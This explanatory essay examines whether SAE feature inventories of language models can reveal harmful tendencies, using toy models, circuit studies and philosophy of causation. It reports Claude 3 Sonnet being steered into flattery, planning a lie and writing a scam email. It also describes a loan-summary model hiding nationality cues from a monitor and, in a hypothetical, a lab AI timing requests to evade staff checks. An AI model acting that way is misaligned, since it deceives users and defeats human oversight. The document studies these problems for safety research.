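# Can lists of single features reveal a model's harmful tendencies?

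## What is a feature inventory, and what is it meant to show?

A feature inventory is a catalogue of patterns that researchers have found in the internal activity of a neural network, each with a short label for the concept it seems to represent. Inventories of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have thousands or millions of entries, such as bridges, Python errors, flattery and biological weapons. They come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Some of the people who build them hope that a complete inventory would let an auditor look for anything dangerous in a model without waiting for the model to misbehave.

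### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the text, often thousands long, called the activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked at one activation from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, after asking it to forget a word. The model replied that it had forgotten the word. This was untrue, because a transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use, cannot forget a word that stays in the text it processes at every step. Something in the activation just before that reply presumably helped to produce it, but a human reader can't interpret the raw numbers.

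Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the numbers of an activation. They measure how strongly an activation shows a pattern by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The best-known evidence that networks represent concepts this way comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues recount in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

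If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with a thousand numbers could hold only a thousand concepts, far fewer than a language model handles. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can get round this limit. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like several others faintly active, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active together. Superposition would also explain why single neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, so often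 respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a few directions out of a large set:

x = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ + error

Here b is a constant baseline, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the strength with which that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all of them. The error is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Training pushes down the sum

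‖error‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The squared error keeps the SAE close to the original activation, and the penalty after it makes the SAE use few features at a time. The number λ sets the trade between them. Nothing in this sum refers to meaning. That many of the resulting directions make sense to people is an empirical finding, and a feature is one of these directions, read as standing for one concept.

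### Labels and tests

The directions an SAE finds are numbered but have no names. When there are millions of them, another language model usually describes each one after reading passages where the feature is strongly active, with the active tokens marked. A common way to check a description is to have a model use it alone to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then score the predictions against where it is actually active. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

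The labels can be slightly wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that was active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". Its automatic label concerned physical action or exertion, but the passages that activated it most suggested that it responds to verbs that take a part of the body as an object or subject. The error is harmless for that feature, but one of the same size in a feature labelled "secrecy" might matter a good deal.

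In the forgetting case, Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas just before the reply. Such a label describes when a feature is active. Finding out whether the feature affects the output takes an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and comparing the outputs. When Templeton and colleagues ablated features one at a time while the model named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the most influential were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that how active a feature is can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

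In steering, the researcher instead adds or amplifies a feature. Setting the internal-conflict feature to twice its highest observed value made Sonnet produce the "forgotten" word and explain that it could not forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have labelled in advance, such as whether a reply is true. A related method finds a direction for a whole behaviour without decomposing the activations, for instance by subtracting the activations of compliant replies from those of refusals. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. The main argument for inventories is that an SAE does not. Templeton and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to look for internal conflict in the forgetting case. They also tried building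 directions by subtraction from the few examples they had used to find their features. In most cases they could not steer with these directions, though they add that such a small trial does not count against these methods in general.

### Acts and dispositions

Sonnet's untrue reply about forgetting is an act, meaning one output on one occasion. A disposition is what a model would tend to do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions occur. "Sonnet pretends to comply when a user asks for something impossible" could be true even if no user ever made such a request, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Templeton and colleagues found that their prompt reliably produced an untrue reply, which is evidence of a very narrow disposition. That evidence doesn't show whether the model would also pretend to have run a test it could not run.

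The claims that matter most for safety are sweeping claims about a model's dispositions. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example "a model will never lie". Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, points out that machine learning normally deals in averages over some range of inputs, whereas this claim covers every input, including ones unlike anything in training. Testers could try a million prompts and still miss one that makes the model lie. But a model has a finite number of parts, and Olah suggests that a complete set of features might let researchers go through them one by one and so draw conclusions about all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

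### Enumerative safety

The proposal had appeared a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they named the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" as a promising tool. The approach became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes its simplest form, in which a model is safe if all its component features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if even one is harmful or has unknown behaviour.

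Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote that a finding such as "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature" would not be quite what they want, because any model that represents the world will have to represent bad behaviour too. They would rather establish that features for deception take no part in particular circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some computation. So the original proposal already required both a list of features and an account of how they are connected. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the strategy to these two Anthropic texts and argues that its strong assumptions about features are probably untrue.

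### The inventory of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published a feature list for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in May 2024, and reissued the paper as a preprint in 2026. The model is long out of date, but the study is still the standard example of what such a list contains.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three SAEs trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live features. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, which an audit of the features alone would miss.

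The live features included ones for manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, secrecy, sycophantic praise and biological weapons. When Sonnet was steered with the sycophantic-praise feature at five times its maximum, it told a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" that the saying was a brilliant expression of wisdom. With the secrecy feature, also at five times its maximum, it planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it had previously refused to write.

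These results show less about the model's tendencies than they may seem to. The "biding time" feature activates most on passages like the lines of a film character waiting years for revenge, and the "treacherous turns" feature responds to descriptions of online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. In both cases, the text is about betrayal by someone other than the model. The steering strengths are also far outside normal operation. When Templeton and colleagues pushed a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and denouncing itself for it, but they note that this does not mean the model would say racist things in ordinary use. Steering shows that the model can produce a behaviour and that the feature can bring it out, but not that the model tends to behave that way without steering. Templeton and colleagues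 write that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be.

### Newer inventories

Some later projects cover chosen areas in depth, and others aim for wider coverage. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Chinese company Alibaba, published 1,758 labelled safety features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find them, the team had a language model rewrite risky queries to remove the risky concept but keep the rest of the wording. Features that were active on the original queries and mostly inactive on the rewritten ones became candidates, and a reasoning model then labelled them. With the best labelling model they tried, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.33, so the labels are a loose guide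 to when a feature will be active. The inventory does not cover deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in order to hide different aims, and the team describes its steering tests as preliminary.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, along with tools for tracing circuits. The Google DeepMind team nonetheless wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

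### Present, active, absent

A feature inventory might support three claims about a model: that it has a particular feature, that the feature is active on a given input, or that it has no features of a certain kind.

A feature's presence is the easiest thing to show, but it is weak evidence of danger. Templeton and colleagues say that the mere existence of their safety-relevant features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since any varied training text contains countless stories of betrayal and flattery. A harmful-sounding feature may even help a model refuse harmful requests. When a user asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the "cannot" in its refusal was a general one for drugs, violence, abuse and other harms. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a request about child trafficking that Qwen refused in English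 but answered in Hindi. The trafficking and exploitation features were much weaker in the Hindi version, and one fell from 0.62 to zero. Removing every feature with an alarming label might well remove part of what makes the model refuse.

Templeton and colleagues think it is more useful to ask when these features activate. Activation links a feature to a particular situation, as with the internal-conflict feature in the forgetting case, but it still has to be interpreted. When Sonnet was asked questions such as "What is it like to be you?", a feature for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity activated. They argue that this need not reflect a malicious goal, because a model might use the same feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless. Inactivity is also ambiguous. Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about the purpose of twenty pornographic websites and tracked three features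 that usually rose when the model recognised one. The model confidently classified OnlyFans as an adult site while all three features stayed nearly inactive. Either other features carried the information or the model's internal association was weak, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Enumerative safety depends on showing that harmful features are absent from a model, which is the hardest claim to support. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest SAE, though Sonnet could list them all. The rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger the SAE has to be to have a feature for it. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with on the order of a billion live features. They think their inventory is probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that a full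 one would take more computation with their methods than training the model did.

The number of safety features found also depends on the SAE's settings. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the output of one layer in the same model, changing only how many features could be active at once. They found 366 safety features with a limit of 20, 1,160 with a limit of 200, and none with a limit of 2,000, although the last SAE reconstructed the activations most accurately. A search that finds no safety features may therefore reflect the SAE's settings rather than the model.

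A missing entry in a feature inventory does not mean that the model lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with no feature for New York City could still represent it by activating one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state".

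## How can harmless parts add up to a harmful tendency?

If a model can represent New York City without a feature for it, it might also have a tendency to mislead people without any feature for misleading them. The invented toy model below makes the arithmetic easier to follow than it would be in a real network. It shows what is possible but gives no evidence of how often real language models work this way.

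Suppose that a model can answer a user's question honestly or misleadingly, and that its active features settle how likely the misleading answer is. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of L mean a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). In the toy model

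log-odds of a misleading answer = −4 + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and 0 when it is not, and wᵢ is the feature's contribution. With no features active, the probability is 1.8%. Log-odds suit this job because a language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other.

### Many weak contributions

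Suppose a hundred features each add 0.06 to the log-odds of a misleading answer. With all of them active, the log-odds are −4 + 6 = 2, and the probability of a misleading answer is 88%. Removing any one feature lowers that probability by only 0.6 points, and activating one feature on its own raises it from 1.8% to 1.9%. A feature has its largest effect when the others have brought the model close to even odds, and even then it adds only 1.5 points. An auditor counting sampled answers would need about 40,000 with the feature and 40,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6-point drop.

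Suppose that in ordinary text each of the 100 features is active 30% of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 are active, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. A misleading answer reaches even odds at 4/0.06 = 66.7 active features, so at least 67 must be active at once to make it the more likely answer. That is about eight standard deviations above the average and happens in fewer than one text in ten trillion. If the model always gives the more likely answer, ordinary testing almost certainly won't bring out a misleading one.

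A model that picks its answers at random, according to their probabilities, would be much easier to catch. On ordinary text, thirty active features raise the log-odds to −2.2, so the model would mislead users about 10% of the time. But this depends on the numbers chosen. With a baseline of −8 and a contribution of 0.12 per feature, it still takes 67 active features to reach even odds, and the rate on ordinary text falls to a little over 1%.

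The tendency appears in a context that activates many of the features together. Suppose a user who has put all their savings into a plan asks whether it will work, and each of the hundred features (for reassurance, optimism, brevity, deference and so on) is active 90% of the time in this situation. Then about 90 are active, the log-odds of a misleading answer are 1.4, and its probability is 80%.

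Even a much weaker link between the features would make a difference. If each feature is still active 30% of the time, but every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number active rises from 4.6 to about 15. Sixty-seven active features is then only 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and roughly one text in a hundred has that many. An inventory that gave only the frequency of each feature would be the same whether or not the features were correlated.

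### Two features that work only together

In a different version of the toy model, two features act as a logical AND. Neither has any effect alone, but together they add 6 to the log-odds of a misleading answer. One might stand for "the user cannot check this" and the other for "the true answer is unwelcome". The probability of a misleading answer is 1.8% when neither or only one is active, and 88% when both are.

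An auditor who steers with one feature at a time will find nothing, and can't feasibly try every pair, because the roughly 12 million live features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet make about 72 trillion pairs. Ablation works much better if the auditor has a text on which both features are active. Removing either one then takes the probability from 88% back to 1.8%, and since fewer than 300 of Sonnet's features are active on a typical token, checking them one by one is easy. Finding such a text is hard, because if each feature is active in one text in a thousand, independently of the other, both are active in one in a million.

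### Two features that are each enough

Now suppose that either feature contributes 6 alone, and that both together also contribute 6. The probability is 88% with one feature or with both, so removing either one from a text where both are active changes nothing. An auditor who only removes features one at a time will conclude that neither matters, though removing both would cut the probability to 1.8%.

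This is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability researchers mostly rely on a test from the philosopher David Lewis (1973), in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. When two causes are each sufficient, neither passes the test, because the other would still have produced the event. Mueller argues that researchers who change one component at a time will therefore systematically miss such causes.

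Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same three arrangements in circuits, calling them ADDER, AND and OR, and compare two ways of intervening. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from an altered prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the altered prompt and restores one normal value. Noising finds complete ANDs but not complete ORs, and denoising does the reverse. Both find ADDERs. Most methods of finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss the backup components in ORs.

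Chen and colleagues then tested the small model GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They removed one or two of the connections leading into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR connections, removing one did very little damage, and for sums, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections nearly always served the same function, as backups would, while the AND connections usually joined different functions. The experiment removed connections between components, not SAE features, but the same logic applies to features.

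*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures redundancy on the same task. Three of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Ablating the three together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

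Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one in any measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore measure each component's effect before and after removing the main components, and look for effects that grow. This method found the known backups far more reliably than scores from the intact model did, but researchers must already know which components are the main ones.

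*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of this apparent repair to counterweights rather than dormant backups. Counterweights are heads that already push against the model's answer in the intact network and push less hard once the main heads are removed. Either way, an auditor who relies on a single ablation underestimates what the removed part was doing.

The probabilities of a misleading answer in the toy model are:

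| Arrangement | None active | One active alone | All active | All active, then one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sum (100 features) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Both needed (2 features) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Either enough (2 features) | 1.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Adding features singly exposes redundancy, and removing them singly exposes an AND. The weak sum escapes both tests.

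### Why pooling detects what single features miss

The weak sum is hard to find by intervening on one feature at a time, but an auditor can also look for it by reading many features at once. Suppose that the auditor has some deceptive answers and some honest ones, and that each of 100 features is slightly more active in the deceptive ones. The difference between the two averages is 0.2 standard deviations. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two groups is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread,

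AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the separation in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. One feature with d = 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56, which is nearly useless.

Adding up the 100 activities increases the difference between the averages 100-fold, to 20. If the features vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √100, to 10, because random ups and downs partly cancel. The combined separation is then 20/10 = 2, and the AUC rises to 0.92. In general, n independent features, each with separation d, have a combined separation of d√n.

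This only works if the auditor knows which way each feature shifts, because adding the features with the wrong signs would cancel the signal along with the noise. Feature labels don't give the direction. About 200 deceptive and 200 honest examples would be enough to get roughly 98% of the directions right, but it can be hard to collect 200 real examples of deception from a model that rarely deceives.

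Correlation between the features changes the result a great deal. If every pair has a correlation of ρ within each group of answers, the combined separation becomes

d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the features have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the separation from all 100 drops from 2 to 0.61, and the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.67. Adding more features barely helps, because the separation can never exceed d/√ρ = 0.63. Summing features averages out the noise that is separate for each one, but not the noise they share. For example, if all 100 are also more active in emotional conversations, their sum will rise in those conversations however many features are added. So a correlation of 0.1 makes the extreme combinations in the weak-sum case far more common and harder to detect from the total.

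Neuroscientists have measured this effect in living brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were watching moving stripes. They asked how much the neurons' joint activity revealed about the direction of movement. Each added neuron contributed less than the one before. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the correlations, the information grew in a straight line. Their formula for the information in N neurons is

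I = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where c is the average amount each neuron contributes before the shared noise takes its toll, and I∞ is the ceiling. They predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would be enough to carry 95% of the information, in a region that has hundreds of thousands. Equal correlations in the toy model lead to a formula of the same form, if information is the square of the separation. With ρ = 0.1, it takes only 171 features to reach 95% of the ceiling.

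Correlation between features can also help separate deceptive from honest answers. Suppose feature A separates them by 0.2 standard deviations, while feature B doesn't separate them at all but shares most of A's noise, with a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times B from A removes much of that noise, raising the separation to 0.46 and the AUC from 0.56 to 0.63. An auditor who checked features one at a time would discard B. Because uninformative neurons can help in the same way, Kafashan and colleagues kept in their analysis the neurons that showed no response to direction, about a third of the total.

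### When is a whole only the sum of its parts?

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, offers a more general way to sort such cases. He calls a property of a system aggregative when it does not depend on how the parts are organised, and he gives four conditions for this:

- Swapping: the property stays the same when parts trade places or equivalent parts replace them.
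- Scaling: adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
- Regrouping: the property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together differently.
- No cooperation: the parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property.

The mass of a pile of stones meets all four conditions. Kistler's *The Material Mind* contrasts it with the stability of an arch, which fails the scaling condition because the arch falls when one stone is removed. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the cooperation condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart. Kistler adds that a property can be aggregative even when the parts interact. The stones in a pile attract each other by gravity, but the mass of the pile is still the sum of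 theirs.

The weak sum meets all four conditions if the property is the log-odds. On the probability scale it fails the cooperation condition, since a feature adds 0.1 points when the others are inactive and 1.5 points near even odds. The hundred separate effects, each measured with the other features inactive, sum to 11 points, but the actual rise is 86. Similarly, amplifiers connected in a row multiply a signal, but Wimsatt treats their total amplification as aggregative because their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale such as decibels. He notes that this is an idealisation, since real amplifiers are close to linear only within a certain range, and outside it even their order matters. Features that add up at ordinary strengths could also stop doing so at higher ones, which would be a reason for caution about steering at ten times a feature's maximum.

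The verdict changes again if the property is whether the model gives the misleading answer at all. If the model always picks the more likely answer, it answers honestly with 66 active features and misleadingly with 67. This property fails the scaling condition, as does one of Wimsatt's own examples, the critical mass of nuclear material.

The AND pair meets the swapping condition, because the order of the features doesn't matter. It fails the scaling condition, because the effect vanishes when one feature is missing, and it clearly fails the cooperation condition. The redundant pair is harder to classify. On the log-odds scale it also fails the cooperation condition, because each feature cancels the other's contribution, which is a kind of hindrance. But Wimsatt notes in a footnote that a logical "or" can be a legitimate way of combining parts in some contexts, and if so the redundant pair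 could count as aggregative. He also admits that his conditions may not be fully independent.

An auditor can't judge how easy a tendency will be to find by how aggregative it is. The weak sum is the most aggregative of the three arrangements and the hardest to catch by testing single features, so a tendency can escape an inventory without being "more than the sum of its parts." The AND pair is the least aggregative, but a single ablation on the right text reveals it.

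Wimsatt also stresses that a property can be aggregative under one way of dividing up a system and not under another. For example, if an SAE had a single feature for "the user cannot check this and the true answer is unwelcome", the AND pair would become an ordinary additive contribution. He warns that researchers tend to look for divisions that make things add up and then treat those divisions as natural. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found that the separate effects of SAE features in real language models often explained most of their joint effect, but left a remainder in all 57 settings they tried.

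### Three senses of "innocuous"

People who call a feature innocuous may mean that its label sounds harmless, that changing it alone has no harmful effect on the model's behaviour, or that it is usually active in harmless contexts. A feature can be innocuous in one of these senses but not in another.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studies what models learn from training examples that carry warnings, such as insecure code marked as insecure. One feature, labelled as responding to code execution patterns, had an activation of 150 to 180 both when the model generated insecure code directly and when a warning framed the text, but under 20 in safe generations. Someone scanning labels for danger would likely overlook this feature. The opposite also happens, as with Sonnet's "treacherous turns" feature, whose label is more alarming than the passages that activate it.

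Whether a feature counts as harmless in the "separate effect" sense depends on the test. In the AND case, each feature looks harmless when someone adds it alone, but decisive when someone removes it from a text that has both. In the redundant case, these results are reversed. In the weak-sum case, each feature looks harmless on either test.

A feature's usual context can mislead because dangerous texts, meaning those that bring out the weak sum, may be rare even among the texts where the feature is active. Suppose that one text in a thousand is dangerous, and that each feature is active in 90% of the dangerous texts and 30% of the others. Then only about 0.3% of the texts in which a given feature is active are dangerous. A labeller who read 20 of these texts, picked at random, would have about a 6% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Labellers usually read passages where the feature is most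 strongly active, which would help if dangerous texts activated it unusually strongly, but they need not do so in the toy model.

A feature is innocuous in the strict sense if its label, its usual contexts, and the effects of adding it alone and removing it alone all look harmless. Each of the hundred features in the weak sum could be innocuous in this sense. They are dangerous because of how often they are active together, which is not a property of any single feature.

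### A parallel from genetics

Genetics has an example of a large effect made of many small ones. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* reports that family and twin studies put the heritability of schizophrenia at about 80%, yet no common genetic variant has a large effect on the risk. *The molecular pathology of schizophrenia* describes a study that compared the DNA of 76,755 people with schizophrenia to that of 243,649 people without it. The study found 287 places in the genome with a statistically reliable link to the condition, and the strongest variant multiplied the odds by only 1.23, which adds 0.21 to the log-odds. A feature in the weak sum adds 0.06, which multiplies the odds by 1.06.

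Thousands of other variants are too weak to pass a significance test individually, but *Genetics of Schizophrenia* reports estimates that common variants together account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in genetic liability. Researchers add up a person's risk variants to get a polygenic risk score. According to *Psychosis Polyrisk Score (PPS) for the Detection of Individuals At-Risk*, one such score explained up to 18% of the variation between patients and controls in the original studies, but only 7% of the variation in liability in the general population. So small effects can add up to a lot even when nobody can yet measure each of them well enough to make good predictions, and the same could easily be true of a model's features. Geneticists have also found rare variants that multiply the odds by more than ten, so a tendency with many small causes can also have a few strong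 ones.

The comparison has limits. Genetic variants exist in DNA whatever method a researcher uses to read it, while the features in an inventory depend on the SAE's size and settings. Interpretability researchers can also remove a feature and rerun the same prompt, whereas geneticists studying people have to rely mainly on statistical comparison.

The most important difference is that people keep the same inherited variants for life, while a model's active features change with every token. Variants from different parts of the genome are mostly inherited independently, so almost nobody has nearly all of the risk variants. But a conversation can activate ninety of a hundred features that contribute to a harmful tendency within a single sentence.

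## Why might a model deceive without a "deception" feature?

In the toy model, a hundred harmless features add up to a misleading answer only because their invented weights all favor that answer. In a real model, something would have to make ordinary parts combine this way. Training is the obvious candidate, since misleading people sometimes earns a better score.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a possible case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Other researchers had trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of it read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to use more critical language about applicants from disfavoured backgrounds, which passed the information to the second copy without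 alerting the monitor. It may have planned this concealment. Because the training task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues guess that it instead learned a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly, but they say only further investigation could settle the question. If they are right, a list of the model's features might include nationality and critical tone but nothing for hiding information.

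### Ordinary habits that find a deceptive route

Some AI safety researchers make a broader argument about systems that are good at solving problems in general. It has four steps:

1. Whether deceiving people would help a system reach its goals is a fact about the world, not a property of the system's thoughts.
2. A capable system has general habits for finding useful facts and getting round obstacles, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into a form that it already knows how to solve.
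3. Training can teach the system to drop thoughts that look deceptive, but it can't remove the general habits without making the system much worse at its work.
4. As the system improves, its habits are therefore likely at some point to combine in a way that takes advantage of deception, in a form that the training did not cover.

In a deliberately fanciful illustration, an AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its training makes it cut off any deceptive thought. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the staff are checking the instructions, but the AI can't think about the checking, so it treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle. When its attempts to study them keep breaking off, it translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format it also uses for strategy games. The solution it finds is to send a dozen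 or so small requests first, and then the long one on a particular weekday. The AI never thinks about deceiving anyone, but its plan gets the instructions past the staff's checks.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of this story. It might be odd for an AI to use a graph when simpler workarounds exist, but a critic would still have to reject one of the four steps.

The first step is weaker than it looks because it depends on the AI's goals. If the AI also strongly wanted to keep the staff informed, slipping instructions past them would defeat that goal, and it would use its problem-solving skill to notice when it was about to mislead them by accident. Whether training can reliably produce such a goal is an open question. A critic could also dispute the third step, since the AI might learn to translate every finished plan back into ordinary terms and check whether it is deceptive.

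In the story, the graph has a node for each member of staff and a weight for how carefully that person checks. The AI has no active "deception" feature, but it represents who is likely to look closely and uses this to choose when to send the request. An auditor who traced where that information went could catch the plan, while one who only searched for alarming labels would probably miss it.

It is also debatable whether the AI in the story deceives anyone. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. The AI avoids scrutiny without trying to make the staff believe anything, so it doesn't meet this definition, though the staff are not much better off than if it had lied to them.

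Something similar happened around 2000, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, pause their copying there and resume it afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed. These organisms had no thoughts to monitor, so misleading behaviour doesn't require a representation of misleading. The simulation is weaker evidence for the fourth step, because the trick evolved through selection over many generations, whereas the argument is about a single system finding one by reasoning.

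Researchers could test this argument by training models on tasks that reward misleading an overseer, and penalising a model whenever a monitor detects a deceptive thought. If the argument is right, the monitor will stop detecting deceptive thoughts while some misleading behaviour continues, especially on kinds of task that the penalty never covered. The gap between detections and behaviour will also be wider in more capable models. If misleading behaviour falls as much as detections do, even on new kinds of task, that would be evidence against the argument. It would be weak evidence if the models were weak, though, because people who accept the argument already expect weak systems to be easy to train out of deception. The argument is therefore hard to refute before strong systems exist.

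### Must everything a model represents have a direction?

Enumerative safety also faces a problem unrelated to motives. A model may represent something without having a feature for it, as in the New York City example. Lewis Smith, who went on to lead the work on deception detectors, discusses this possibility in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Researchers often say that networks represent concepts as directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Smith distinguishes a weak version, that some or many of the concepts a network uses are directions in its activations, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported, partly because SAEs keep finding directions that make sense. But finding more of these directions does little to show that a network has no other kinds of representation.

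Certifying a model from a list of features requires the strong version and also monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times a step in a program has run. A network could devote a direction to such a counter, but someone who looked only at the texts where it was active would struggle to label it. Smith also found features in small language models that carried the number of a noun, singular or plural, in one grammatical task. The texts that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower role, so a label based on those texts would have missed what the features did in that task.

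Making the SAE larger doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough spare capacity might learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This list would be longer than the network's own six directions but would describe the network less well. Similarly, a "deceiving a customer" feature in a very large SAE might be a combination that the SAE has memorised, while the network uses only the simpler parts.

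### A chess program that brings its queen out early

A system can have a tendency that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example, a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" (quoted in Chandler, 2000, *On Being Inexplicit*). The program did behave this way, but nothing in it represented queens coming out or the early part of the game. Chandler retells the philosopher Robert Cummins's suggestion of how this could work. The program favors both moving low-value pieces and making aggressive moves. Early in the game, low-value pieces can rarely make aggressive moves, so the high-value pieces tend to come out.

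The tendency depends on the board as well as on the two rules. In a version of chess where pawns could attack from the first move, the same program would probably leave its queen on its starting square. Someone with a complete and correct list of the rules would still have to work out what they do in a real game. A language model could mislead people for a similar reason. Suppose it prefers short answers and reassuring ones. These preferences do little harm when the news is good, but they could produce a seriously misleading answer when the truth is bad and takes a while to explain.

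In Dennett's terms, a system represents information explicitly if it contains a physical structure with that information as its meaning and some mechanism for reading the structure. A direction that later layers use would qualify. A system represents information tacitly if it behaves in accordance with the information but contains no such structure. For example, a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without looking them up. Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. A chess player might look up the rule for moving a knight, but something then has to apply the rule, and if that always meant looking up another rule, the player would never move.

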